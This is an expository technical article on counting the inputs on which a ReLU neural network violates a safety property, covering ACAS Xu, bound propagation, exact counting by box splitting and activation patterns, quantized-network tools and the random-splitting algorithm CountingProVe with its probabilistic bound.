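# Counting the inputs on which a ReLU network violates a safety property

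## Neural network verification and the violation rate

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some region, or else finding an input on which it does not. Testing cannot give such a proof, because the region usually holds far too many inputs to test them all. Most research addresses the yes-or-no question of whether any input in the region violates the requirement. The counting version of the problem is to find how many inputs violate it, or what share of the region they fill. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) named the counting version in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. DNN stands for deep neural network, and the hash sign is the usual mark of a counting problem in complexity theory.

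### ReLU networks and the yes-or-no problem

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result z through a simple function. In a ReLU network, the hidden units (those between the input and the output) use ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A hidden unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern lists which hidden units are on and which are off. For a fixed pattern, every step of the calculation is linear, so the network is linear on each set of inputs that share a pattern. A network with n hidden units has at most 2ⁿ patterns.

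A network small enough to work out by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose any output above 1/4 is dangerous. At the input (1, 1) the hidden units give 1 and 0, so y = 1, which is dangerous. At (1, 0) they give 0 and 1, so y = −1, which is safe. At (0.9, 0.6) they give 0.5 and 0.3, so y = 0.2, which is just below the limit.

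A property consists of an input region and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in it. Here the region is the unit square and the condition is y ≤ 1/4. A violation is an input in the region whose output breaks the condition, such as (1, 1). Marzari and colleagues write P for the region and Q for the negation of the desired output condition, so Q holds for bad outputs. The decision problem is whether a given network N has an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. The answer is SAT (for "satisfiable") if such an input exists, and UNSAT if none does, so UNSAT means that the network is safe. A program that answers the question is called a verifier, and when the answer is SAT it normally also returns the violation it found. For the toy network the answer is SAT, and the verifier could return (1, 1).

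The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested the verifier of the same name on an early prototype of the system, made up of 45 ReLU networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The 45 networks cover the combinations of two further quantities, the previous advisory and a time variable, which the developers fixed at a handful of values each. Every network has 300 hidden units in six layers, which is tiny by modern AI standards but still large enough to be hard to verify.

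The counting literature often uses property φ2, which covers encounters with an intruder that is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft. It requires that "clear of conflict", the advisory to carry on as before, never get the highest score, which would rank it as the worst of the five options. Katz and colleagues checked 36 networks and found violations in 35. They report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a network whose last advisory was a turn may give turns better scores even when the intruder is distant. A violation of φ2 therefore may or may not be dangerous.

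That leaves 35 networks with the same verdict (Marzari and colleagues put the number at 34), and the verdict gives no way to rank them. A verifier returns SAT whether one input in the region violates the property or nearly all do. For example, a second network that outputs y − 0.74, where y is the toy network's output, gives 0.26 at (1, 1). Under the same limit of 1/4, it also gets SAT, with the same counterexample. But its violations fill less than one ten-thousandth of the square, at the corner, while the original network's violations fill a sizeable part.

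The other information a verifier returns with its verdict is not much help in estimating the violation rate either. A verifier stops at the first violation it finds, which depends on the order of its search. Running time does not indicate the rate. When Marzari and colleagues ran a modern verifier, α-β-CROWN, on five of the ACAS Xu networks, it returned SAT for three, each after slightly more than eight seconds.

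### From a verdict to a count

Marzari and colleagues start from the violation set, which they write Γ: all inputs x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. The #DNN-Verification problem takes the same network, region and output condition as the decision problem and asks for |Γ|, the number of inputs in that set. A raw number means little without the size of the region, so they mostly work with the violation rate:

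violation rate = |Γ| / |{x : P(x)}|

The violation rate is the share of a region's inputs that violate the safety property. In a small example, the inputs are the 10,201 points of the unit square whose coordinates have two decimal places. Of these, 8,951 are violations, so the violation rate is 87.7%. The definition uses a grid because the points can be counted only if there are finitely many. On a continuous region, the violation rate is the volume of the violation set divided by the volume of the region.

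The safe rate is one minus the violation rate. Any method that can count violations can also count safe inputs by running again with the output condition negated. A method that only produces lower bounds can therefore also give an upper bound on the violation rate. For example, if at least 95% of the region is safe, at most 5% violates the property.

Marzari and colleagues give five uses for a count. A developer could rank candidate networks by violation rate and pick the one with the lowest. Training could aim to lower the rate. The rate could also be used to estimate the probability that the network takes an unsafe action. If the method also identifies the violating inputs, a separate safety mechanism (a "shield") could block unsafe actions on them, and a developer could add them to the training data.

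Building a shield requires the locations of the violations, which the violation rate does not provide. Ranking candidates requires only the rate, but it must be precise enough to tell them apart. Interpreting the rate as a probability also requires assuming that every input in the region is equally likely, and there is no reason to expect this of real encounters between aircraft.

Counting began with binarized networks, before the approach had its current name. The weights in these networks are all +1 or −1, and each unit outputs one of two values. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (2019), Baluta, Shen and colleagues translated such networks into logical formulas and estimated how many assignments satisfy them. Those counts do not carry over to real-valued networks because converting a network from one kind to the other generally changes which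 inputs violate the property, as Marzari and colleagues point out.

### Bounds, splits and guarantees

Nearly every formal method for counting violating inputs uses all or part of a decision verifier.

Bound propagation starts from the ranges of the inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's value. The simplest version uses plain intervals. In the half of the toy square where x2 is at most 1/2, x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −1 and 1/2, so the first hidden unit outputs between 0 and 1/2. x1 − x2 lies between −1/2 and 1, so the second unit outputs between 0 and 1. The output y is the first unit's output minus the second's, so it lies between −1 and 1/2. The upper end is above 1/4, so the calculation cannot rule out a violation, and this piece of the region, usually called a cell, stays undecided.

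The cell is safe. If the first unit is off, y cannot be positive. If it is on, then x1 is greater than 1 − x2, hence greater than 1/2 and greater than x2, so the second unit is on too and y = 2·x2 − 1, which is at most 0. The true maximum of y on this half is 0, while the interval bound was 1/2. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores the relation between the two units. It combines the largest value of the first unit, which occurs only at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1/2, with a value of zero for the second, which occurs only when x1 is no greater than x2, and no input meets both conditions.

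Better methods propagate linear functions of the inputs, which keep some track of how the units move together. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe the standard version. Suppose a unit's z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Then ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l), and on or above the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier can choose α to suit the case. On the lower half of the toy square the best choice for the second unit is α = 1/3, which gives

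y ≤ (x1 + x2)/3 − (x1 − x2)/3 = 2·x2/3 ≤ 1/3

This improves on 1/2 but does not reach 1/4. *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, works through a slightly larger example with two hidden layers, where the gains are similar in size. Interval bounds give an output range of −56 to 32 and linear bounds give −42 to 24.3, while the exact range is −33 to 18.9.

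Branch and bound reduces the slack by splitting cells. When the bounds on a cell are inconclusive, the verifier cuts the cell in two, bounds each part separately, and repeats until it has decided every part or found a violation. In the toy example, it can cut the undecided half of the square at x1 = 1/2. In the left quarter, x1 + x2 − 1 is never positive, so the first unit stays off and y is at most 0. In the right quarter, x1 − x2 is never negative, so the second unit outputs x1 − x2 and needs no approximation. The straight-line bound on the first unit then gives y ≤ −x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 1/4. The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/4, at x1 = x2 = 1/2. A violation needs y to exceed 1/4, so both quarters are safe and no further cuts are needed.

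A verifier can also split on a hidden unit, solving one problem with the unit on and another with it off. In the worst case it must go through every activation pattern, and with 300 hidden units there can be 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to check. Good bounds make the search much shorter in practice, since many units are fixed on or off after a few splits. Katz and colleagues report that on the 35 networks that violate φ2, each with 300 hidden units, the nested splits in Reluplex went about 44 deep on average. The 35 runs still took nearly 23 hours of computing in total.

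A verifier is sound if it never returns a false verdict, and complete if it always reaches a verdict in finite time. Bound propagation by itself is sound but incomplete; it reached no conclusion on the lower half of the toy square, for example. Splitting on hidden units restores completeness, because once every unit is fixed as on or off, the problem is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve exactly. These guarantees apply to the algorithm, and its software implementation may fall slightly short of them. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic and monitors its accumulated rounding error, and Katz and colleagues list stronger soundness guarantees as future work. When used for counting, an incomplete verifier leaves some safe cells undecided, and Marzari and colleagues warn that the final count can then be too high.

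### Why counting is at least as hard as deciding

The decision problem is already hard. Katz and colleagues stated that it is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. No known algorithm is fast on every instance of such a problem. The original proof had gaps in showing both membership in NP and NP-hardness, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired them. In the repaired proof, the solution to check is an activation pattern, which a linear program can check in polynomial time, so the difficulty lies in finding the right pattern. The paper also shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

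Counting violations is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, since the count shows whether there are zero. Counting problems of this kind belong to the class #P, which consists of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Marzari and colleagues prove hardness by turning a logical formula into a ReLU network with one input per true-or-false variable, so that each assignment satisfying the formula corresponds to exactly one violation. A fast way to count violations would therefore also be a fast way to count satisfying assignments, which is one of the hardest problems in #P.

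For this proof, Marzari and colleagues use the construction from Katz and colleagues and assume, for simplicity, that every input is either 0 or 1. Without that assumption, the original construction fails because a small sub-network meant to reject inputs that are not close to 0 or 1 accepts every input between 0 and 1, as Sälzer and Lange showed. Their replacement computes ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. With this change, the one-to-one match between assignments and violations also holds for real-valued inputs. The violations are then isolated points, which have no volume, so the argument covers counts but leaves open how hard it is to compute volumes.

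The Verona group calls the problem #P-complete in its 2023 paper but #P-hard in Marzari's thesis. #P-hardness is the weaker claim, since it means that the problem is at least as hard as any in #P, but not that it belongs to #P. The difference doesn't matter for computing a violation rate.

Approximating the count does not automatically avoid this difficulty. Baluta and colleagues observe that, for binarized networks, no polynomial-time randomized method can guarantee a count within any chosen relative error of the truth, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. The same reasoning applies to ReLU networks. An estimate guaranteed to be within, say, 10% of the true count must be zero when the count is zero and positive when it is not, so it would also decide whether any violation exists. An estimate that may be off by one percentage point of the whole region need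 not decide this, because it can be 0.5% for a perfectly safe network and still be within the allowed error. Much of the disagreement over methods is about which of these two kinds of accuracy a user needs.

### The rival approaches

Exact counting either uses a complete verifier to check smaller and smaller cells for violations, or goes through the activation patterns and adds up the violating part of each linear piece. Random splitting, which Marzari and colleagues introduced as CountingProVe, cuts the region at random until it reaches a cell small enough to count exactly, then scales the result up into a bound that holds with a stated confidence. Sample-based labelling, used by the later algorithm ε-ProVe, draws inputs from each cell and labels the whole cell safe or unsafe based on their outputs, with a statistical guarantee on the error. Methods with proved bounds use bound propagation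 and splitting to add up the cells that are certainly safe and those that are certainly in violation, and the undecided remainder is the gap between the lower and upper bounds. Plain random sampling draws inputs from the whole region and reports the fraction that violate the property, with a margin of error and without using a verifier.

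## Exact counting by solver calls and activation patterns

An exact count has no margin of error and no chance of being wrong. It can rank any two networks whose violation rates differ, and it can distinguish a rate of zero, which proves the network safe on the region, from a tiny one. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues counted exactly 374 inputs that a small medical classifier misclassified in a region of 2,951,578,112, or about one in eight million. A random sample of a million inputs would probably have contained none of them.

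An exact counter also shows where the violations are, because it builds its total from pieces of the region that contain only violating inputs. A shield needs these locations. The drawback is the amount of computation, which depends on how the counter divides the region. It can split the region into boxes until no box mixes safe and violating inputs, or divide it by activation pattern.

### Cutting the region into boxes

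The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues runs a complete verifier up to twice on each cell. The first run looks for a violation. If it returns UNSAT, the whole cell is safe and adds nothing to the count. If it returns SAT, a second run, with the output condition negated, looks for a safe input. If the second run returns UNSAT, every input in the cell is a violation, and the counter adds the cell's full size to the total. If both runs return SAT, the cell is mixed, so the counter cuts it into two equal halves and repeats the procedure on each. Marzari and colleagues used this procedure to count 8,951 violations among the 10,201 grid points in their example. The counter works with any complete verifier, so it benefits from improvements in verifier speed.

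The toy network shows what happens on a continuous region. Its output is y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) on the unit square, and any output above 1/4 is a violation. The square as a whole is mixed. After a cut at x2 = 1/2 the lower half is safe and the upper half is mixed, and a further cut at x1 = 1/2 leaves two mixed quarters. By the time the mixed cells are squares of side 1/8, there are only three of them. Violating cells cover 12/64 of the area and safe cells 49/64. The violation rate is therefore between 18.75% and 23.44%. (Each cell here includes its upper and right edges but not its lower and left ones, so that neighbouring cells do not overlap.)

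The three mixed squares lie along the line x1 + x2 = 5/4, which forms part of the border between safe and violating inputs and crosses each square from corner to corner. Cutting such a square into quarters gives one safe square, one violating square and two mixed squares, which the line again crosses from corner to corner. Each round of cutting therefore doubles the number of mixed squares, so they never disappear. There are six at side 1/16 and 192 at side 1/512, where they cover 0.07% of the region.

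So the recursion does not end on a continuous region unless the whole border runs along the cuts. Even with a complete verifier, which finishes every run, the recursion needs infinitely many runs. On a grid the recursion ends, because a cell eventually holds a single point. Marzari and colleagues assume a grid and remark that their methods would not need one if the verifier could handle continuous values. That seems too optimistic for the exact counter, since the toy recursion would run forever even with a perfect verifier. Stopping at a smallest cell size gives proven lower and upper bounds instead of an exact count.

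The border is also why the computation grows so quickly with the number of inputs. In a region with d inputs, the border has d − 1 dimensions, so halving the side of the cells multiplies the number of mixed cells by about 2^(d−1) but only halves their total volume. Making the undecided share ten times smaller therefore takes roughly ten times as many cells with two inputs and 10,000 times as many with five.

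The published running times are consistent with this. Marzari and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each, on inputs between 0 and 1. The three networks with two inputs took 196, 210 and 234 minutes. The counter returned no answer within 24 hours on networks with five or ten inputs, or on property φ2 of ACAS Xu. The times did not follow the violation rates. Of the three networks that finished, the slowest had the lowest rate, 20.78%, and the fastest had a rate of 55.22%. Three networks are too few to establish much, but we would expect this result if the counter spends most of its time along the border.

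Two-input networks also do little to show that the method is useful. The main experiments in the paper used grids with three decimal places. If the exact counter ran on the same grid, the unit square held 1,002,001 points, and an ordinary computer can evaluate a network with 64 hidden units on all of them in about a second. A verifier is worth using when the grid is too large for brute force. With five inputs, the same grid has about 10¹⁵ points, which is too many for brute force, but the recursion did not finish on five inputs either.

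### Adding up activation patterns

Within one activation pattern the network is linear, so the condition for a violation is a linear inequality. The violating inputs with that pattern form a polytope (a polygon if there are two inputs), whose volume a program can compute exactly. Adding these volumes over all patterns gives the exact violation rate on the continuous region.

The toy network has two hidden units and therefore four patterns. The two diagonals of the square separate them, and each covers one triangle.

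| First unit | Second unit | Triangle | Output y | Violating part | Area of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | left | 0 | none | 0 |
| off | on | bottom | x2 − x1 | none | 0 |
| on | off | top | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 > 5/4 | 9/64 |
| on | on | right | 2·x2 − 1 | x2 > 5/8 | 9/128 |

In the top triangle, the violations are half of the corner beyond the line x1 + x2 = 5/4. That corner is a right triangle with two sides of length 3/4 and an area of 9/32, and half of it is 9/64. In the right triangle, the violations have x2 between 5/8 and x1, which makes a right triangle with two sides of length 3/8 and an area of 9/128. The total is 27/128, so the violation rate is 21.09%. (On the grid with two decimal places it is 2,147 points out of 10,201, or 21.05%.)

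For a larger network, a solver must find which activation patterns occur. The program translates the network into a logical formula, in which each hidden unit contributes a linear equation for its value z and the ReLU rule for its output. It adds the input region and the violation condition to the formula. The solver returns an input that satisfies the formula. The program reads off that input's activation pattern, computes the volume of all violations that share it, adds a condition that rules the pattern out, and runs the solver again. When the solver returns UNSAT, no violations remain outside the patterns already found.

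On the toy network, the loop needs three calls. The first might return (1, 1), where only the first unit is on. With that pattern excluded, the second might return (1, 0.9), where both units are on. The third returns UNSAT. The solver never returns an input from the two harmless patterns, because the formula already includes the violation condition. Downing and colleagues describe a similar loop that excludes one input at a time and so needs one solver call per solution. Excluding a pattern removes a whole polytope of violations in one step.

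The maximum number of activation patterns depends on the number of units and the number of inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line, and n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. For 32 units the maximum is 529 pieces, although 32 on-or-off choices have more than four billion combinations. With five inputs, the lines become four-dimensional hyperplanes and the maximum is 242,825. A second layer of 32 units can divide each piece into as many pieces again, so the maximum rises to about 280,000 with two inputs and 59 billion with five. The same calculation for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and six layers of 50 units, gives about 2 × 10³⁸.

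These are upper limits, and a network may have far fewer patterns on a particular region. If the region is small, bound propagation can often show that many units stay on or off throughout it, and those units create no new pieces. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the limit grows as a power of the layer width, and the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of layers. Pattern enumeration is therefore most promising for networks with few inputs and few layers.

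*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) distinguishes finding the polytopes from computing their volumes. Finding all the polytopes is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula, and computing the volume of even one is NP-hard, mainly because of the number of dimensions. Guaranteeing a bound on the error of an approximate volume is also NP-hard. The volume of a box is easy to compute because it is the product of the side lengths. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) also notes that splitting on hidden units, a technique behind the fastest decision verifiers, produces regions that are hard to integrate over.

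### Weighted model integration and symbolic execution

Several research communities have arrived at the sum over patterns from different starting points. Weighted model integration, the method Morettin and colleagues use, comes from probabilistic reasoning. It takes a formula Δ made of linear inequalities and true-or-false conditions, together with a weight function w, and computes

WMI(Δ, w) = Σ ∫ w(x) dx

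The sum runs over every consistent assignment of true or false to the individual conditions that satisfies Δ. Each assignment describes a polytope, over which we integrate w. If w is 1 everywhere, each integral is a volume, and the violation rate is the WMI of "in the region and in violation" divided by the WMI of "in the region". For the toy network, this gives (9/64 + 9/128) / 1. A different w can give some inputs more weight than others.

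Morettin and colleagues applied an exact solver of this kind to a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $35,000 a year from their working hours, years of experience and hourly wage. Increasing any of these inputs should never make a high income less likely, so they computed how often the network broke this rule. One version broke it for one of the inputs on 20% of the domain by volume, despite a test accuracy of about 90%. The network had only two hidden layers of eight units, and the paper describes scaling beyond very simple models as an open problem.

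An attempt to speed up the program gives up part of the exact answer. The program first uses bound propagation to remove units that cannot switch within the region. It then chooses up to four of the remaining conditions and fixes each as true or false, which divides the problem into as many as 16 parts. In choosing these conditions, it draws samples and gives priority to conditions that hold in about half of them. It solves the parts one by one and keeps a running total. If the user only wants to know whether the safe rate exceeds a required level, the program can stop as soon as the total passes that level, because the remaining parts can only add to it.

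Symbolic execution, a technique from software testing, runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and records the conditions under which the program follows each path through its if-statements. A ReLU is an if-statement, so a path through a ReLU network is an activation pattern. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed translating ReLU networks into ordinary programs for this kind of analysis. In *NeuroSPF*, Usman, Noller and colleagues (2021) built a tool that translates the networks into Java and passes the result to an existing symbolic execution tool.

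Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") runs a program on actual numbers and records the symbolic conditions along the path taken. *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea in a tool named SpaceScanner. The tool runs the network on concrete inputs, skips any input whose response it has already recorded, and measures the set of inputs behind each new response. The result is an interval that certainly contains the true probability and narrows as the tool explores more paths.

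Suppose the first two inputs on the toy network are (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9). They belong to the left and top triangles, where violations cover a total area of 9/64. Nothing is known about the other half of the square, so the violation rate is between 14.1% and 64.1%. A third input, (0.9, 0.5), adds the right triangle and narrows the interval to between 21.1% and 46.1%. Any input from the bottom triangle then fixes the rate at 21.09%. If the inputs are drawn at random, large polytopes tend to be found early and small ones late, so the last part of the interval can take much longer to close than the first.

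Converse and colleagues also tried SpaceScanner on an ACAS Xu network. They let two of the five inputs vary, by at most 5% of their range, and computed the probability of each advisory around a set of reference inputs. Boetius and colleagues cite an average time of 33 minutes per problem. Each of these problems is much smaller than an exact count for φ2, where all five inputs vary.

Reachable-set methods find the same polytopes without concrete inputs. They push the whole input region through the network one layer at a time and split the current set in two whenever a unit is on in one part of it and off in another. The toy square first splits along x1 + x2 = 1 and then along x1 = x2, which leaves the four triangles. Impossible patterns never arise because the method only splits nonempty sets. Boetius and colleagues cite Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues (2023) for a version that measures the resulting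 polytopes to check fairness.

### Counting on quantized networks

A quantized network stores its numbers with few digits, which saves memory and power on small devices such as medical implants. In their experiments, Downing and colleagues used numbers with eight binary digits, four of them after the point, so values moved in steps of 1/16. An input between −1 and 1 then has 33 possible values, which makes the region finite, and a count covers the inputs that the network can receive. The tool also includes rounding in its formulas, so it avoids the wrong verdicts known to arise from treating a computer's rounded numbers as real numbers.

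The tool, VerQ2, combines symbolic execution with counting. Each unit has three cases instead of two, since a value can also hit the largest number the format can hold. VerQ2 goes through the units in order and uses a general-purpose solver, Z3, to discard combinations of cases that no input can produce. In the worst case, the number of solver calls grows like 3ᴺ for N units. VerQ2 reduces this number in practice by tracking the sign of each quantity, which sometimes settles a case without the solver. It also keeps an input known to satisfy the earlier conditions and checks whether that input satisfies the next one, which takes much less computation than a new search.

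At the end of each path, VerQ2 counts the inputs that satisfy all the conditions. Downing and colleagues tried Barvinok and LattE, two programs that count the whole-number points in a polytope, but neither could finish simple cases within an hour, so they used the one-at-a-time loop with Z3. To keep the loop short, they count the misclassified inputs, which are usually much rarer than the correctly classified ones.

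The main test used 16 networks trained to detect Parkinson's disease from voice measurements, with ten regions each and a limit of 30 minutes per region. VerQ2 found the exact number of misclassifications in 119 of the 160 cases and only a lower bound in the other 41. The exact counts took about a minute on average, whereas Downing and colleagues estimate that trying every input would have taken most of a day per region.

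The result is weaker evidence for counting than for verification. In 114 of the 119 exact cases the count was zero, which a decision verifier could also have established. VerQ2 found a nonzero count in only the other five. The loop makes a solver call for every misclassified input, so it works best when there are very few of them. A violation rate of 1% in a region of three billion inputs would require 30 million calls.

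Violation rates can be higher in smaller regions. In one example with 1,089 inputs, Downing and colleagues found that one network misclassified 12 and another 273. On average over 11 regions, however, the first network classified 90.4% of inputs correctly and the second 95.4%. Both rankings come from exact counts, but they differ because they cover different inputs.

### ProVe_SLR

*Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) returns to boxes and greatly reduces the computation needed to check each one. Its tool, ProVe_SLR, extends an earlier counter called ProVe and uses bound propagation alone instead of a complete verifier. If the bounds show that all outputs from a box are bad, the tool counts the whole box as violating. If they show that none are, it counts the box as safe. Otherwise it cuts the box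 in two. One pass through the network thus replaces up to two full verifier runs, but the tool makes extra cuts when the bounds are too loose to settle a box that is entirely safe or entirely in violation.

SLR stands for symbolic linear relaxation, the method that keeps the bounds tight. For every unit the tool stores two linear functions of the inputs, a lower bound L(x) and an upper bound U(x) on the unit's value z before the ReLU. Let l be the smallest value of L on the cell and u the largest value of U. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit may be on or off, and the tool bounds its output by

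u/(u − l) · L(x) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (U(x) − l)

The upper bound is the usual straight line. The lower bound has a fixed slope, whereas other verifiers choose the slope for each case. On the lower half of the toy square, the slope for the second unit is 2/3 instead of the best value, 1/3. The output bound is then y ≤ x2 − x1/3, which has a maximum of 1/2, no better than plain intervals. After one cut at x1 = 1/2, the bound is 1/4 in both quarters, which proves them safe. The better slope also needs that cut, so the fixed slope, which takes less computation, requires no extra cuts here.

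The other gain comes from parallel computing. A counter has to settle every cell, whereas a decision verifier can stop at the first violation. Cells at the same level of the splitting tree do not depend on each other, so ProVe_SLR places them all in a single array and processes each in its own GPU thread. Memory then becomes the bottleneck, because linear bounds need two numbers per unit for every network input, while plain intervals need only two per unit. For a network with 13 inputs and layers of 64 units, linear bounds require 1,664 numbers per layer and cell instead of 128. The tool had to write partial results to disk during the runs, which accounts for much of the remaining time.

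ProVe_SLR finished on all seven test networks using a desktop graphics card. Four of them steer a robot from distance readings, and their safety property forbids driving forward when an obstacle is close ahead.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Violation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 4.3, φ2 | 5 | 300 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| ACAS Xu 4.9, φ2 | 5 | 300 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| ACAS Xu 5.8, φ2 | 5 | 300 | 2.2% | 4 h 35 min |
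| Navigation 1 | 9 | 32 | 27.98% | 3 h 46 min |
| Navigation 2 | 9 | 32 | 20.88% | 4 h 20 min |
| Navigation 3 | 9 | 32 | 25.62% | 3 h 12 min |
| Navigation 4 | 13 | 128 | 22.13% | 5 h 41 min |

Marzari and colleagues report average time savings of about 64% on ACAS Xu and 80% on the robot networks. These figures are minimums because the older method did not finish on any of the seven networks, so the comparison uses the 24-hour time limit as its running time. The older method also used plain intervals and no parallel computing, and the experiment does not show how much each difference contributed to the savings.

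Running time depends on more than the number of inputs, since the networks with nine and 13 inputs took less time than two of the three ACAS Xu networks. The robot networks have fewer hidden units, which usually makes the bounds tighter and reduces the number of cuts. Among the ACAS Xu networks, the one with the fewest violations took the longest.

These results do not remove the underlying growth. To illustrate how long the older method takes, Marzari and colleagues estimate about 28 hours for five inputs with 12 splits each, based on 5 · 2¹² cells. This calculation treats the inputs as if the counter could split each one separately. Halving every input 12 times divides the region into 2⁶⁰ boxes, and a border running through them could leave around 2⁴⁸ mixed, so the worst case is far longer than 28 hours.

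The published algorithm works on a continuous region and continues until no undecided cell remains. This never happens when the border is slanted, so the finished runs must have stopped at some finite resolution, perhaps that of the computer's own numbers, and the reported rates may not be strictly exact. They are consistent with the bounds that Boetius and colleagues proved using a different tool, which contain the rates for all three ACAS Xu networks. Those bounds were less than 0.7 percentage points apart after one hour.

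## Estimating the count by random splitting

An exact counter is slow because it has to classify every cell of the region. CountingProVe, the random-splitting algorithm of Marzari and colleagues, counts exactly in only one small cell in each run and scales the result up. This leaves a small chance that the reported bound is false. That chance comes only from the algorithm's random choices, so it can be calculated in advance without any assumption about the network. With the published settings it is at most 0.8% for each bound, and twice as many runs would reduce this limit to 0.006%. The algorithm produces bounds for networks on which the exact counter returned nothing in 24 hours.

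### The method for logical formulas

CountingProVe adapts a method for counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula, which Gomes, Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2007 in *From Sampling to Model Counting*. An older approach draws satisfying assignments at random and measures the share in which some variable is true. It then fixes that variable to true, counts the satisfying assignments of the simpler formula and divides by the share. This works only if the draws are close to uniform, which is hard to achieve, and biased draws can make the count wrong by any factor.

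Gomes and colleagues use the samples only to choose a variable that is true in about half of them. They set that variable by a coin flip and multiply the remaining count by 2. Suppose the formula has M satisfying assignments and the variable is actually true in two thirds of them. The estimate is then 4M/3 or 2M/3, depending on the coin, and its average is M even if the samples are bad.

Repeating this step makes the formula small enough for an exact counter. On a circuit-design formula with nearly 9,000 variables, the tool fixed about 3,000 of them in half an hour, and an exact counter solved the remaining formula in under two minutes. This gave a lower bound of 5.9 × 10¹³³⁹ satisfying assignments, with 99% confidence. Exact counters alone had produced no count after 12 hours.

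With counts this large, a lower bound can be useful even when it is far too low. For one puzzle with 5.4 × 10³³ solutions, the method gave a lower bound of 1.2 × 10³⁰, 4,500 times too low. A developer would learn very little from a violation rate with that kind of error, so CountingProVe needs much tighter settings.

### The algorithm

One run of CountingProVe starts with the whole region and repeats three steps:

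1. Draw inputs at random from the current cell and keep the violations among them.
2. Take the next input dimension in turn, and cut the cell at the median of those violations along it.
3. Flip a coin to decide which side to keep, and discard the other.

After s cuts, an exact counter finds the violation rate in the cell that remains. The run's estimate for the whole region is

estimate = 2^(s − β) × (violation rate in the cell) × (cell's share of the region)

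The product of the last two factors is the share of the whole region taken up by violations in the final cell. The factor 2^s corrects for the s halvings, and β is a positive number chosen to lower the estimate. After t runs, the algorithm returns the lowest of the t estimates as its lower bound on the violation rate.

In the toy network, violations fill 27/128 of the unit square, or 21.09%. Half of them lie to the right of x1 = 23/32. If a run cuts there and keeps the right side, the remaining cell has 9/32 of the area and a violation rate of 3/8. Ignoring β, the estimate is 2 × 3/8 × 9/32 = 27/128, the true fraction. Keeping the left side gives the same estimate because it holds the other half of the violations.

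The published algorithm tries the exact counter before every cut and stops each attempt after a fraction of a second. Most of those attempts would fail while the cell is still large, so in their experiments Marzari and colleagues made a fixed number of cuts before the first attempt, 17 in the two-input experiments and 45 for most larger networks.

### Why the bound holds

Let V be the true violation rate. At each cut, a given violation lies on one side or the other, and the coin keeps that side with probability 1/2. The violation therefore survives s cuts with probability 2^−s. If it survives, the estimate counts it 2^(s − β) times, so on average the estimate counts it 2^(s − β) × 2^−s = 2^−β times. This is true of every violation, and therefore

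average estimate = 2^−β × V

Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average: it reaches k times the average with probability at most 1/k. An estimate above V is more than 2^β times the average, so a single run overestimates V with probability at most 2^−β. The reported bound is the lowest estimate, which is too high only if all t estimates are. Since the runs are independent,

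probability that the lower bound is false ≤ (2^−β)^t = 2^−βt

Marzari and colleagues chose β = 0.02 and t = 350, so βt = 7 and the chance of error is at most 2^−7, or about 0.8%. This confidence comes from taking the minimum of 350 runs, since a single run at this β has an error bound of 2^−0.02, or about 98.6%.

The published proof doesn't address the fact that the number of cuts, s, can depend on the coin flips. A run stops when the exact counter succeeds, which may happen sooner on some sides than on others. Among runs with the same s, a violation may therefore survive more or less often than 2^−s. The result still holds. Suppose each violation starts with a weight of 1, which doubles whenever the violation survives a cut and becomes 0 when the run discards it. Each coin flip leaves the average weight at 1, so the average across all runs is still 1 when they stop.

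The proof also assumes that the count in the final cell is exact, but a lower bound does not require this. If the counter stops at some finest resolution and counts only boxes it has proved violate the property, the estimate can only fall, so the bound remains valid.

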